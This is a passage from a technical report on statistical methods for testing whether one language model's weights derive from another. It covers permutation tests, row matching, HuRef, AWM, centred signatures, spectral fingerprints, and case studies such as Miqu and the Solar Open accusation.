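A low p-value is evidence that the two models' starting weights were not independent, which can also happen without copying. Two developers who used the same software with the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) could start from identical random weights. The test might then correctly reject independence even though neither used the other's trained model. This is unlikely for large models from separate companies, but an examiner should check for it when both developers used the same public training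 code.

Other p-values for weight similarity rely on stronger assumptions. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), which introduced the MDIR method, uses both models' weights to calculate an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles). The method assumes that this matrix is uniformly random if the models are unrelated. It then searches for the reordering of units that best fits the matrix and multiplies the p-value by the number of possible reorderings to account for the search.

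For a model with 4,096 numbers passing between layers and a typical match between related models, the formula gives a p-value of roughly 10 to the power of −570,000. But independently trained models share some structure, as their cosines show, so the matrix may not be uniformly random even when the models are unrelated. In that case the p-value would be too small. The permutation test avoids this problem because its baseline comes from the actual weights of the two models.

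### Why shuffling rescues L2 distance

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their test works where raw distance failed because it "effectively standardizes the raw distances", meaning that it expresses them relative to the average and spread of suitable comparison values. They offer this as a hypothesis without deriving it, but the formula connecting distance with norms and angles explains why it should be true.

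If a and b are the weights of one layer in the two models, and πa is a shuffled version of a, then:

‖πa − b‖² = ‖πa‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 Σ(πa)ᵢbᵢ

Shuffling moves the weights without changing their values, so ‖πa‖ = ‖a‖. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) makes the same point about reordering in general. The first two terms are therefore the same for the original and all its shuffled copies. Only the last term, which contains the inner product Σ(πa)ᵢbᵢ, can change. Because the norms are fixed, ranking the copies of a layer by distance is the same as ranking them by inner product or cosine.

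This removes the problem of weights that grow or shrink during training. The table below takes two models from the earlier example, in which the reference model has a norm of 100, and adds the typical distance after shuffling, assuming that shuffling reduces the cosine to about zero:

| Suspect model | Norm | Cosine with reference | Distance from reference | Typical distance from shuffled reference |
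|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant, norm doubled | 200 | 0.9 | 118 | 224 |
| Unrelated, small norm | 50 | 0 | 112 | 112 |

The descendant is much closer to the reference than to the shuffled copies, while the unrelated model is about equally far from all of them.

The test can detect smaller differences than this one. Matrix U in a layer of Llama 2 7B has about 45 million weights. If they otherwise have no pattern, the 1/√n estimate used earlier gives a typical cosine of about 0.00015 after shuffling. Llemma's cosine of about 0.5 with Llama 2 is thousands of times larger.

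Shuffling also corrects for some of the similarity between independent models. For example, normalisation weights are mostly positive, which makes even independent models look similar. They stay mostly positive in any order, so they raise the scores of the shuffled copies as well as the original.

Zhu and colleagues add up the distances for all the layers, so the total distance may not rank the copies in exactly the same order as the total inner product. But if the original order gives the smallest distance in every layer, as one would expect for a descendant that has kept its parent's order, it also gives the smallest total.

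The p-value also doesn't depend on some of the choices that make published distances hard to compare. For example, averaging over the 32 layers instead of summing divides every distance by 32, which doesn't change their ranking.

### Matching rows instead of shuffling

The main weakness of the L2 version is that small p-values require many shuffles. A p-value of one in a million would require about a million distance calculations, each involving billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a faster statistic whose distribution for independent models is known in advance.

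The test uses the matrix U from one layer of each model. Each row of U contains the incoming weights of one hidden unit. The examiner calculates the cosine between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second. For Llama 2 7B, this takes about 121 million cosines per layer. A standard algorithm then pairs the rows of the two matrices one-to-one to maximize their total similarity.

If one model derives from the other, row 1 should usually match row 1, row 2 should match row 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the matching should be a random order, for the same reason that the original has a random rank in the L2 test. The examiner measures the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where h is the number of rows and dᵢ is the difference between the position of row i and the position of its match:

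r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

A value of 1 means that every row matches the row in the same position, and values near 0 mean that the matching has nothing to do with the original order. Suppose a matrix has four rows, and the algorithm matches rows 1 and 2 with their counterparts but swaps rows 3 and 4:

| Row in first model | Matching row in second model | dᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
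| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value using a standard approximation based on the t-distribution, which gives 0.10 here. The exact p-value is 0.17, because 4 of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.8. The approximation is much better with thousands of rows, although extremely small p-values still should not be taken literally.

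The statistic is very sensitive when layers are large. With 11,008 rows, a correlation of about 0.35 in a single layer gives a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can store at full precision.

The examiner then combines the p-values for all the layers by Fisher's method. This adds up their logarithms, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each layer:

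X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₃₂)

Fisher's method can combine many weak results into a strong one. If all 32 layers had a p-value of 0.10, unremarkable for a single layer, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002. The method requires the layers' p-values to be independent of one another when the two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues prove this using the fact that a developer can reorder the hidden units of one layer without affecting the units of any other.

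A second version of the statistic compares activations instead of weights. The examiner runs both models on the same inputs and records each hidden unit's activations in a row. The p-value is valid for any inputs, and Zhu and colleagues used random token sequences. Code for both versions is public. In *LLM Model Tracing*, Ahmed documents an option that applies the weight version to all matrices of equal shape instead of only U.

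### Results for 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 published models with the same design as Llama 2 7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent according to public documentation. All the tests gave low p-values for all 69 related pairs. The following results are for Llama 2 7B and eight of the other models:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Documented relationship | L2 with 99 shuffles | Matching weights | Matching activations |
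|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (first version) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna v1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Related | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Orca 2 | Related | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama | Related | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
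| Llemma | Related | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The test identifies Code Llama and Llemma as easily as the lightly fine-tuned models, despite their hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. It also separates the two versions of Vicuna, a useful check because version 1.1 came from the first LLaMA and version 1.5 from Llama 2.

The p-values for independent models are spread between 0 and 1, as expected, because every value is equally likely when two models are independent. The 0.98 for the first LLaMA is therefore not stronger evidence of independence than the 0.26 for OpenLLaMA.

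The p-value of 0.01 for the related models is the lowest that 99 shuffles can give, so it does not show how strong the evidence is. It is also weak evidence when an examiner tests many pairs. With a cut-off of 0.01, one or two of the 141 independent pairs should fall below it by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 210 gives a cut-off of about 0.00024, which keeps the risk of even one false accusation across all 210 pairs below 5%. A p-value that low would take at least 4,199 shuffles per pair. The row-matching statistics don't have this problem, because they give related pairs p-values low enough to pass almost any cut-off.

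Twelve of the 21 models belong to the Llama 2 family, and they form 66 of the 69 related pairs. The results therefore provide less evidence about how reliably the test detects descendants of other models. This does not affect the false positive rate, which the theorem guarantees.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it did not separate related from independent models. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, yet its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the first LLaMA or Amber, which were trained independently. Shuffling cannot improve this measure because a shuffled copy gives the same outputs as the original, so all the comparison values are the same.

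### Miqu and a pair of near-identical models

The row-matching test also works on larger models, and Zhu and colleagues used it on one with a disputed past. Miqu-70B is a language model from the French company Mistral AI that leaked online, as the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later confirmed. The test compared it and two other models of the same shape with Llama 2 70B:

| Compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value from matching weights |
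|---|---|
| Miqu-70B | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B | 0.539 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2 70B. The p-value, like a distance, does not show which model derives from the other. That has to be established from other evidence, such as Miqu appearing months after Meta published Llama 2. The test found no sign that Llama 3.1 inherited Llama 2's weights, even though Meta made both models and they have the same general design.

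A harder test for false positives is a pair of independent models that are as similar as possible. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same text from different random starts, both with the OLMo design, are such a pair. Their p-values at four points during training were:

| Training so far (tokens) | L2 with shuffles | Matching weights | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 |
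| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 |

None of the 12 values is below 0.05. The two lowest, 0.07 and 0.06, are not suspicious, because 12 independent tests would have a better than even chance of producing at least one value that low. There is also no sign that the models became harder to tell apart as they learned from the same text.

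The experiment covers only one pair, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 received, so on its own it would be weak evidence about the false positive rate. It serves as a check that the software works and that the assumptions are reasonable for ordinary training. The theorem provides the argument that longer training on the same data does not cause false positives.

### How both verdicts can be right

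In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues concluded that comparing parameters directly "is not feasible", because Llemma was further from Llama 2 than three independent models were. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of distance and easily identified Llemma as a derivative of Llama 2. The results are compatible because Xu and colleagues looked for one cut-off that would work for every suspect, while Zhu and colleagues gave each pair of models its own baseline.

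If Llama 2's norm is about 86 and Llemma's is about 218, as estimated earlier, Llemma's distance from a shuffled Llama 2 would be about √(86² + 218²), or 234. Llemma's published distance from the real Llama 2 is 189, which is larger than the first LLaMA's 121 but smaller than 234. The first LLaMA would also be about 121 from the shuffled copies, so its distance is not evidence of any relationship.

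The published distance for Llemma may be wrong, judging by its cosine, but correcting it would not change the conclusion. With the more plausible norm of 104, Llemma would still be closer to Llama 2 (about 96) than to the shuffled copies (about 135). Zhu and colleagues calculated their own distances but published only the p-values, which would be low in either case, so we can't tell from their results which figure is correct.

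A low p-value does not indicate how much of the parent's weights a descendant has kept. Vicuna v1.5 and Llemma both have a p-value of 0.01, although Llemma was trained much further. In a model with billions of weights, even a very small cosine can be statistically significant. An examiner who wants to know how closely two models are related should therefore report the distance or cosine along with the p-value.

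The permutation test depends on the units staying in their inherited positions, so the owner of a suspect model can defeat it by shuffling the units before releasing the weights. Zhu and colleagues designed a separate test for reordered, pruned or resized models, but unlike the permutation test, it does not guarantee an exact p-value.

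## Comparing weights that have been reordered, pruned or resized

Distance, cosine and the permutation test all compare each weight with the one in the same position in the other model, which can fail when one model was pruned from the other. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 28 of its 32 layers and narrowing them. The smaller model's eleventh layer comes from the larger model's twelfth, so comparing layers with the same number pairs the wrong ones from there on. The matrices within each layer also differ in shape. Matching by position can also fail when a descendant's hidden units are in a different order, or when a developer reuses only some of a model's parts.

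The inherited information is still in the weights, but not at fixed positions. An examiner can calculate quantities that don't depend on the order of the units, or work out which parts of the two models correspond before comparing them. Several recent methods combine the two approaches.

### Products that cancel the order

A hidden layer has an incoming matrix and an outgoing matrix. Each entry of their product is a sum with one term per hidden unit:

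(W_out W_in)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (W_out)ᵢₖ (W_in)ₖⱼ

Reordering the units changes both matrices, but it only changes the order of the terms in this sum, so the product stays the same.

Attention works in a similar way. To decide how strongly one token should influence another, the model multiplies the first token's list of numbers, x, by a query matrix W_Q and the second token's list, y, by a key matrix W_K. It then takes the inner product of the results:

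score = (xW_Q)·(yW_K) = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

The score depends on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The following invented matrices, with each row in brackets, all give the same product:

| Version | W_Q | W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, 0) | (2, 1), (0, 4) | (4, 8), (6, 0) |
| Columns swapped | (2, 1), (0, 3) | (1, 2), (4, 0) | (4, 8), (6, 0) |
| First column doubled in W_Q and halved in W_K | (2, 2), (6, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 4) | (4, 8), (6, 0) |

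The first entry of the product is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 in the original and 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 after the swap. The swap lowers the cosine between the old and new query matrices to 0.29, even though the model computes exactly the same function. Unlike their product, W_Q and W_K therefore have partly arbitrary entries.

The product still depends on the order of the numbers that pass between layers, which is also arbitrary. In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues cancel this order too, by multiplying each product on both sides by token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. This gives three invariant terms for each layer:

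Mₐ = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ

M_b = X̂ W_V W_O X̂ᵀ

M_f = X̂ W₁ W₂ X̂ᵀ

X̂ contains the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information attention passes on, and W₁ and W₂ are the hidden layer's incoming and outgoing matrices. Each term is a table with one row and one column per chosen token, so its size doesn't depend on the model's size. Zeng and colleagues choose the rarest tokens in a large collection of text, because further training should change their embeddings least. They use only the last two layers, which gives six tables per model.

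The ten descendants of the first LLaMA scored 0.914 to 0.9995 for similarity on these terms, and the four independent models scored 0.0003 to 0.032. The groups are still far apart, but Chinese-Alpaca, the lowest-scoring descendant, fell to 0.914 from a plain weight cosine of 0.995. Products are less stable because they combine the changes in several matrices. If training leaves two matrices with cosines of c₁ and c₂ to their originals, and the changes are unrelated, their product has a cosine of roughly c₁c₂ to the original product. For example, two cosines of 0.5 would give 0.25. HuRef's terms have four factors, because the embeddings appear twice.

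The terms also don't cancel every change that leaves a model's outputs the same. Zhu and colleagues describe uncancelled changes involving the normalisation weights that make descendants of Llama 2 score about as low as independent models.

### Matching the units twice

Zhu and colleagues designed their robust matching test for models whose units may be in any order. It uses the structure of the hidden layers in Llama-like models, which compute:

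output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries, so unit 5's value from the gate matrix G is multiplied by its value from the up matrix U. A unit's rows in G and U therefore have to move together when the units are reordered.

The examiner runs both models on the same passages from Wikipedia and records the two numbers for every hidden unit. A matching algorithm pairs the units of the two models by their gate numbers, and then pairs them again by their up numbers. The statistic is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of pairs. The earlier row-matching test instead compared a single set of pairs with the original order. An invented layer with four units shows the difference:

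| Suspect model | Matches by gate | Matches by up | Correlation of gate matches with original order | Correlation between the two sets of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy, units reordered | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent model | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Comparing the two sets of matches can distinguish the reordered copy from the independent model, because both sets recover the same reordering in the copy. Comparing the weights in their original order can't distinguish the two models.

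Because of this robustness, the test no longer guarantees exact p-values. That guarantee relied on reordering the units, which doesn't change the robust statistic. If two independent models both learned a unit that responds to French, matching by the gate numbers and matching by the up numbers might both pair those units, and the two sets of matches would agree without any copying.

So far there is little sign of this. The 21 models with Llama 2's design include 141 independent pairs, and their results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. All 69 related pairs gave values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. But the 141 pairs come from only six separately trained base models, which can be paired in only 15 ways.

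For the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same text, the p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive points in training. At least one of four valid p-values would be this low about 10% of the time, so the result is not alarming. But the p-values would also be expected to fall steadily if the models were gradually learning similar units, so the experiment is worth repeating with longer training. Until then, an examiner should not treat a p-value such as 0.01 as a reliable 1% risk of a false accusation.

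### Finding the layers reused in Llama 3.2

The robust test can also compare single layers, including layers of different widths. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which parts of Llama 3.1 8B went into the two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They compared every layer of the large model with every layer of each small one and counted a value below 0.0001 as a match. The 3B model required 32 × 28 = 896 comparisons. If the values behave like p-values, even one false match among these is unlikely.

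| Model | Layers | Numbers passed between layers | Hidden units per layer | Layers matched to Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 13 |

Each of the 3B model's 28 layers matched a layer of the 8B model, in the same order. The 8B model's four unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, which are six apart. This regular spacing is itself strong evidence, because false matches would not produce it.

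The 1B model begins with the first six layers of the 8B model, continues with layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and ends with layers 31 and 32. Three of its layers had no match. The spacing suggests that they came from layers 24, 27 and 30 and that later training changed them too much for the test to detect.

The matches also show which hidden units Meta kept. The 8,192 units in the first layer of the 3B model match units spread across all 14,336 in the original, so Meta did not keep just the first 8,192.

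The test also found matches for the Sheared-LLaMA models, which plain cosine similarity could not distinguish from unrelated models. It matched all 32 layers of the 2.7B version and 23 of the 24 layers of the 1.3B version to layers of Llama 2 7B.

A match for one layer doesn't prove that the developer copied that layer's weights. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna v1.5, which derives from Llama 2, replaced one hidden layer with a new one twice as wide, and trained the new layer from random weights to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. Every new layer still matched its counterpart in Llama 2, with values between about 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻²⁶, even though it had inherited no weights. Imitating the old layer closely enough apparently recreated units that the test could match.

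This makes the test harder to evade, but it also means a match for one layer could result from distilling that layer. For Llama 3.2, Meta's account of pruning makes copying the more likely explanation.

Zhu and colleagues use the same property to test models without gated layers, such as GPT-2. For each model, they train a gated layer to reproduce the outputs of an ordinary layer, then compare the two gated layers. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while three pairs of independent models gave values between 0.36 and 0.77.

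Testing matrices one at a time can show which ones a developer has reused. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines layers from Mistral 7B with layers of a different design. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models using the earlier row-matching test, which assumes that units have kept their order. In the first layer, the query matrices gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰, but the gate and up matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72. An average over the whole model could have hidden this difference.

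### AWM: align the embeddings, then compare attention

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method that needs only the weights. It comes from the same research group as HuRef and has two steps.

The first step is to match the numbers that pass between layers in one model to those in the other. For each model, the examiner arranges the embeddings of all tokens that both vocabularies contain in a table with one row per token, so each column shows how one of the numbers varies across the tokens. An assignment algorithm pairs the columns of the two models to maximize their total similarity, ignoring signs, and then records which paired columns have opposite signs. About 100 shared tokens are enough for this step.

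In the second step, the examiner applies this correspondence to the query and key matrices and compares them layer by layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that *REEF* applies to activations. For each weight matrix, CKA uses a table of how similar every pair of columns is. Llama-like models encode word order by rotating the query and key vectors, so certain further rotations of both matrices leave attention unchanged. These rotations don't affect CKA because they preserve lengths and angles. The final score is the average over all layers and both kinds of matrix. If the models have different numbers of layers, the assignment algorithm pairs the layers first.

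Zeng and colleagues use the corrected CKA formula, which leaves out the tables' diagonals. With the standard formula, the separation between ordinary fine-tuned models and unrelated ones was about a twentieth as large.

They tested 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: SFT, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding the ability to process images or sound, and upcycling, which copies a model's layers to build a larger model with several alternative versions of each. For the 90 unrelated pairs, they compared ten 7B models with one another, then ten 13B models. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair (an AUC of 1). The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, for two versions of OpenLLaMA.

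For most of the related pairs, they report how many standard deviations the score is from the average score for unrelated pairs. The percentages below are approximate similarities converted back from those figures.

| Descendant | Main change | AWM similarity | Standard deviations, AWM | Standard deviations, HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 99.95% | 355 | 44 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruning | 84% | 298 | 7.6 |
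| Llemma 7B | Continued pretraining, 700 billion tokens | 71% | 250 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Continued pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 38% | 135 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruning | 30% | 106 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruning | 3.8% | 12 | 0.3 |

AWM clearly does better than HuRef when a model has been heavily changed. HuRef's scores for Qwen2.5-Coder and both Llama 3.2 models are within one standard deviation of the average score for unrelated pairs.

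The AUC is perfect, but the lowest-scoring related model, Llama 3.2 1B, scores only about 3.8%, two and a half times the highest unrelated score. Its score may be low because Meta removed half of the layers and half of the numbers that pass between them. The 12 standard deviations overstate how secure this gap is, because they come from a small set of very low scores and don't translate into a reliable p-value. For this model, the layer-by-layer matches that Zhu and colleagues found are much stronger evidence.

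Zeng and colleagues evaluate AWM mainly by how well it ranks pairs, which doesn't require a fixed cut-off. Any cut-off between 1.5% and 3.8% would separate the related from the unrelated pairs among these 150, but that range is known only from the pairs' own scores. The 90 unrelated pairs come from 20 models in about ten series, including LLaMA, Qwen and Baichuan, and about half of the related pairs involve descendants of Llama 2. The test is still broader than most in this field.

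The method can't compare models that share no tokens or that lack query and key matrices. It would also probably miss cases where a developer reused only a model's hidden layers, because its second step covers only attention.

### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury compare the hidden layers instead. For each layer, they multiply the outgoing matrix by the incoming one:

M = W_out W_in

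Reordering the hidden units leaves M unchanged, as shown above. So does doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones.

M is not yet a good measure of descent, because independent models have something in common here. Each layer in these networks adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Thakur and Khoury found that training such a network makes the diagonal entries of M unusually large, and mostly negative, whatever the random start. They therefore subtract the average diagonal entry. If M has d rows and columns, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then:

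R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

They list the entries of R as a vector and divide it by its length to get the layer's signature, φ. The lineage score for models A and B is the average cosine over all n layers:

score = (1/n) Σ φₗᴬ · φₗᴮ

An assignment algorithm pairs the layers first, in case they are in a different order. Two invented products show what centring does:

| | Model A | Model B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
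| M | (−3, 1), (2, −1) | (−1, 2), (0, −3) | 0.55 |
| R | (−1, 1), (2, 1) | (1, 2), (0, −1) | 0 |

Both products have an average diagonal entry of −2, and this accounts for all of their similarity. In small GPT-2-style models, centring reduced the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Thakur and Khoury built two benchmarks:

- **52 pairs of very small networks.** They trained two reference models with 16 layers on artificial data. They then compared them with 30 descendants, made by fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or adding noise, and with 16 independent models and six distilled ones.
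- **45 pairs of small language models.** These have about 30 million weights and learned from simple children's stories. Three reference models served for testing, with 21 descendants, three distilled models and 21 comparisons between models with different random starts.

The lineage score had an AUC of 1 on both benchmarks, but so did plain weight cosine, so undisguised copies don't show that the new method is needed. The difference appeared after Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units. They measure the margin as the difference between the average related and unrelated scores, divided by a typical standard deviation:

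| Benchmark | Measure | Margin, original order | Margin, units reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 pairs | Weight cosine | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| 52 pairs | Centred signature | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 45 pairs | Weight cosine | 30.7 | 0.8 |
| 45 pairs | Centred signature | 31.0 | 31.0 |

Reordering the weights lowered the AUC of weight cosine from 1 to 0.86 on the 52 pairs. In a test of four published models with about seven or eight billion weights each, reordering reduced the cosine between the models and their fine-tuned versions by more than 93%, but changed the lineage score by less than 0.0000001.

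Among the published descendants of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored above 0.99, but Code Llama, a harder case, scored only 0.336. This is lower than its plain cosine of about 0.53, as one would expect of a product of two changed matrices, but still far above the scores of the seven independent models. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven scored below 0.00005, but their own table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. Because they set the cut-off at the highest independent score, the correction raises it eightfold, though this does not change the result for Code Llama.

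Each design also needs its own cut-off. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.20 in another set of very small networks and 0.004 in the small language models. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that two or three reference models per benchmark are too few to establish a false positive rate, however many pairs they form.

The score can reflect partial reuse. When Thakur and Khoury copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 layers of a reference model into an independent one, the score rose almost linearly with the number of layers copied. They counted a model as related only if at least half of its layers came from the reference. Under this report's broader definition of derivation, a model with four copied layers is also a descendant.

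The centred signature can only compare models that have the same number of layers and pass the same number of values between layers, so it can't compare Llama 3.2 3B with its parent. It also depends on the order of those values. Thakur and Khoury reordered only hidden units, but reordering the values passed between layers would reorder the rows and columns of M. HuRef and AWM do allow for this second kind of reordering.

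### Spectral fingerprints

Two methods from 2026 reduce each matrix to a summary of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change these values, and an examiner can compare the summaries even when the models have different shapes.

*Who Built This Model?*, from August, uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, which it calls spectral energy. This equals the matrix's Frobenius norm, so an examiner can calculate it directly from the weights. For each kind of matrix, the method lists each model's norms from the first layer to the last and stretches the shorter list to the length of the longer one. It then correlates the two lists and averages the results over all kinds of matrix.

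In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, independent models from different sources usually scored lowest, models of different sizes from the same series scored higher, and models with a shared base scored highest. Separately comparing the directions of the stretches helps to distinguish models with the same base.

The middle group is a problem for detecting derivation. Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B come from the same developer and a similar training process, but neither necessarily contains the other's weights. A raised score may therefore reflect similar training. *Who Built This Model?* criticises AWM for scoring such pairs as low as independent models, but a low score is correct if neither model inherited weights from the other.

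He and colleagues published the other method in October. They take the 128 largest singular values of each layer's gate matrix and divide them by their sum, so that the resulting shares p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. The layer's feature is:

f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The value f is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the matrix's stretching. Four equal singular values give f = 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. He et al. divide the layers into eight groups by depth and average f within each group, so each model is represented by eight numbers. They measure the similarity of two models as the squared correlation between their two sets of eight numbers.

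Of the 29 pairs of models tested, 15 were related and 14 were unrelated. Nine ordinary related pairs scored at least 0.97. The other six related pairs, most of which involved pruned, quantized or distilled models, scored at least 0.91. The unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. A version of Mistral 7B cut from 32 layers to 26 scored 0.92.

The separation is wide, but eight numbers are a thin basis for an accusation. If the numbers for unrelated models were random, a score above 0.91 would occur about once in 4,000 pairs. In reality, neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the eight numbers carry less information than eight random ones, and two models whose features both rise smoothly with depth could score highly by coincidence. Squaring the correlation also means that a rising pattern and a falling one count as a match. All 14 unrelated pairs came from different model families, so they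 don't show whether models with a shared recipe would score highly, as they did in *Who Built This Model?*

An 8-bit quantized copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 0.91, lower than the 4-bit copy's 0.93, although the 8-bit copy should be closer to the original. The way the software read the quantized files may explain this.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they assume and in how many separately trained models support them.

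| Method | Main assumption | How to set the cut-off | Independent models behind the evidence | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust matching (Zhu and colleagues) | Independent models' gate and up matches don't agree | Fixed in advance, as for a p-value (0.0001 for single layers) | 6 base models, plus the OLMo pair | Models that the examiner can't run |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | Embeddings and attention keep enough of their inherited structure | None fixed; AUC only | 20 models in about 10 series | Models without shared tokens or query and key matrices |
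| Centred signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | The values between layers keep their order | Highest score of a known independent model | 2 and 3 reference models; 7 published models for Llama 2 | Models with different numbers of layers or of values between them |
| Spectral energy (*Who Built This Model?*) | Norms follow a distinctive pattern across layers | From the average scores of the three groups | More than 110 pairs, not all independent | Shared weights as against a shared recipe |
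| Gate entropy (He and colleagues) | Eight numbers identify a model's origin | Between the related and unrelated scores | About 10 families in the 29 pairs | Models without gate matrices, except by substituting another matrix |

When the suspect model has the same shape as the reference, the centred signature is quick to compute, and AWM can check whether the values passed between layers have been reordered. When the suspect has been pruned or resized, the robust matching test gives the most informative result because it shows which layers correspond. The spectral methods are better for choosing which models to examine than for proving derivation, since two models can have the same pattern of norms or singular values without sharing weights.

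## Public accusations based on weight statistics

Researchers usually test weight comparison on models whose origins they already know, but in a public accusation the origin is in dispute and the accuser chooses the statistic. Zhu and colleagues linked Miqu to Llama 2 with a test whose error rate they could calculate. Two other accusations relied on simpler statistics without a calculable error rate. In January 2026, the head of a Korean AI company accused a rival, Upstage, of copying a Chinese model, then apologised within days. His statistic would have been high for almost any two language models. A July 2025 accusation against Huawei has stronger evidence but is still unproved.

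### The claim about Solar Open 100B

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop AI models that don't depend on foreign ones. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judges originality by whether a model started from random weights and whether its developer can trace all of its training. Upstage, one of five teams, presented its 100-billion-weight model, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed online that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

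Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives his figure as 96.8% in certain sections of the models. Sionic AI's correction of the claim, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives it as 0.99 and reports similarities between 0.94 and 0.99 depending on the layer. The two figures may therefore describe different layers, but neither is good evidence of copying.

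### Why unrelated normalisation weights look alike

At several points in each layer, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it to keep their overall size steady. It then multiplies each number by its own normalisation weight, γ:

outputᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / √(average of all xⱼ²)

Developers usually start every γ at 1, and most remain positive after training. Two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction even if their high and low values fall in different places, as in this invented example:

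| Model | Normalisation weights | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 |
| B | 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |

The products of the original weights add up to 4.00, and each list has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. If each list's mean is subtracted first, the products are −0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01, which add up to 0, so the cosine is 0. This subtraction is called mean-centring, and the cosine of the centred lists is the Pearson correlation, r, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places.

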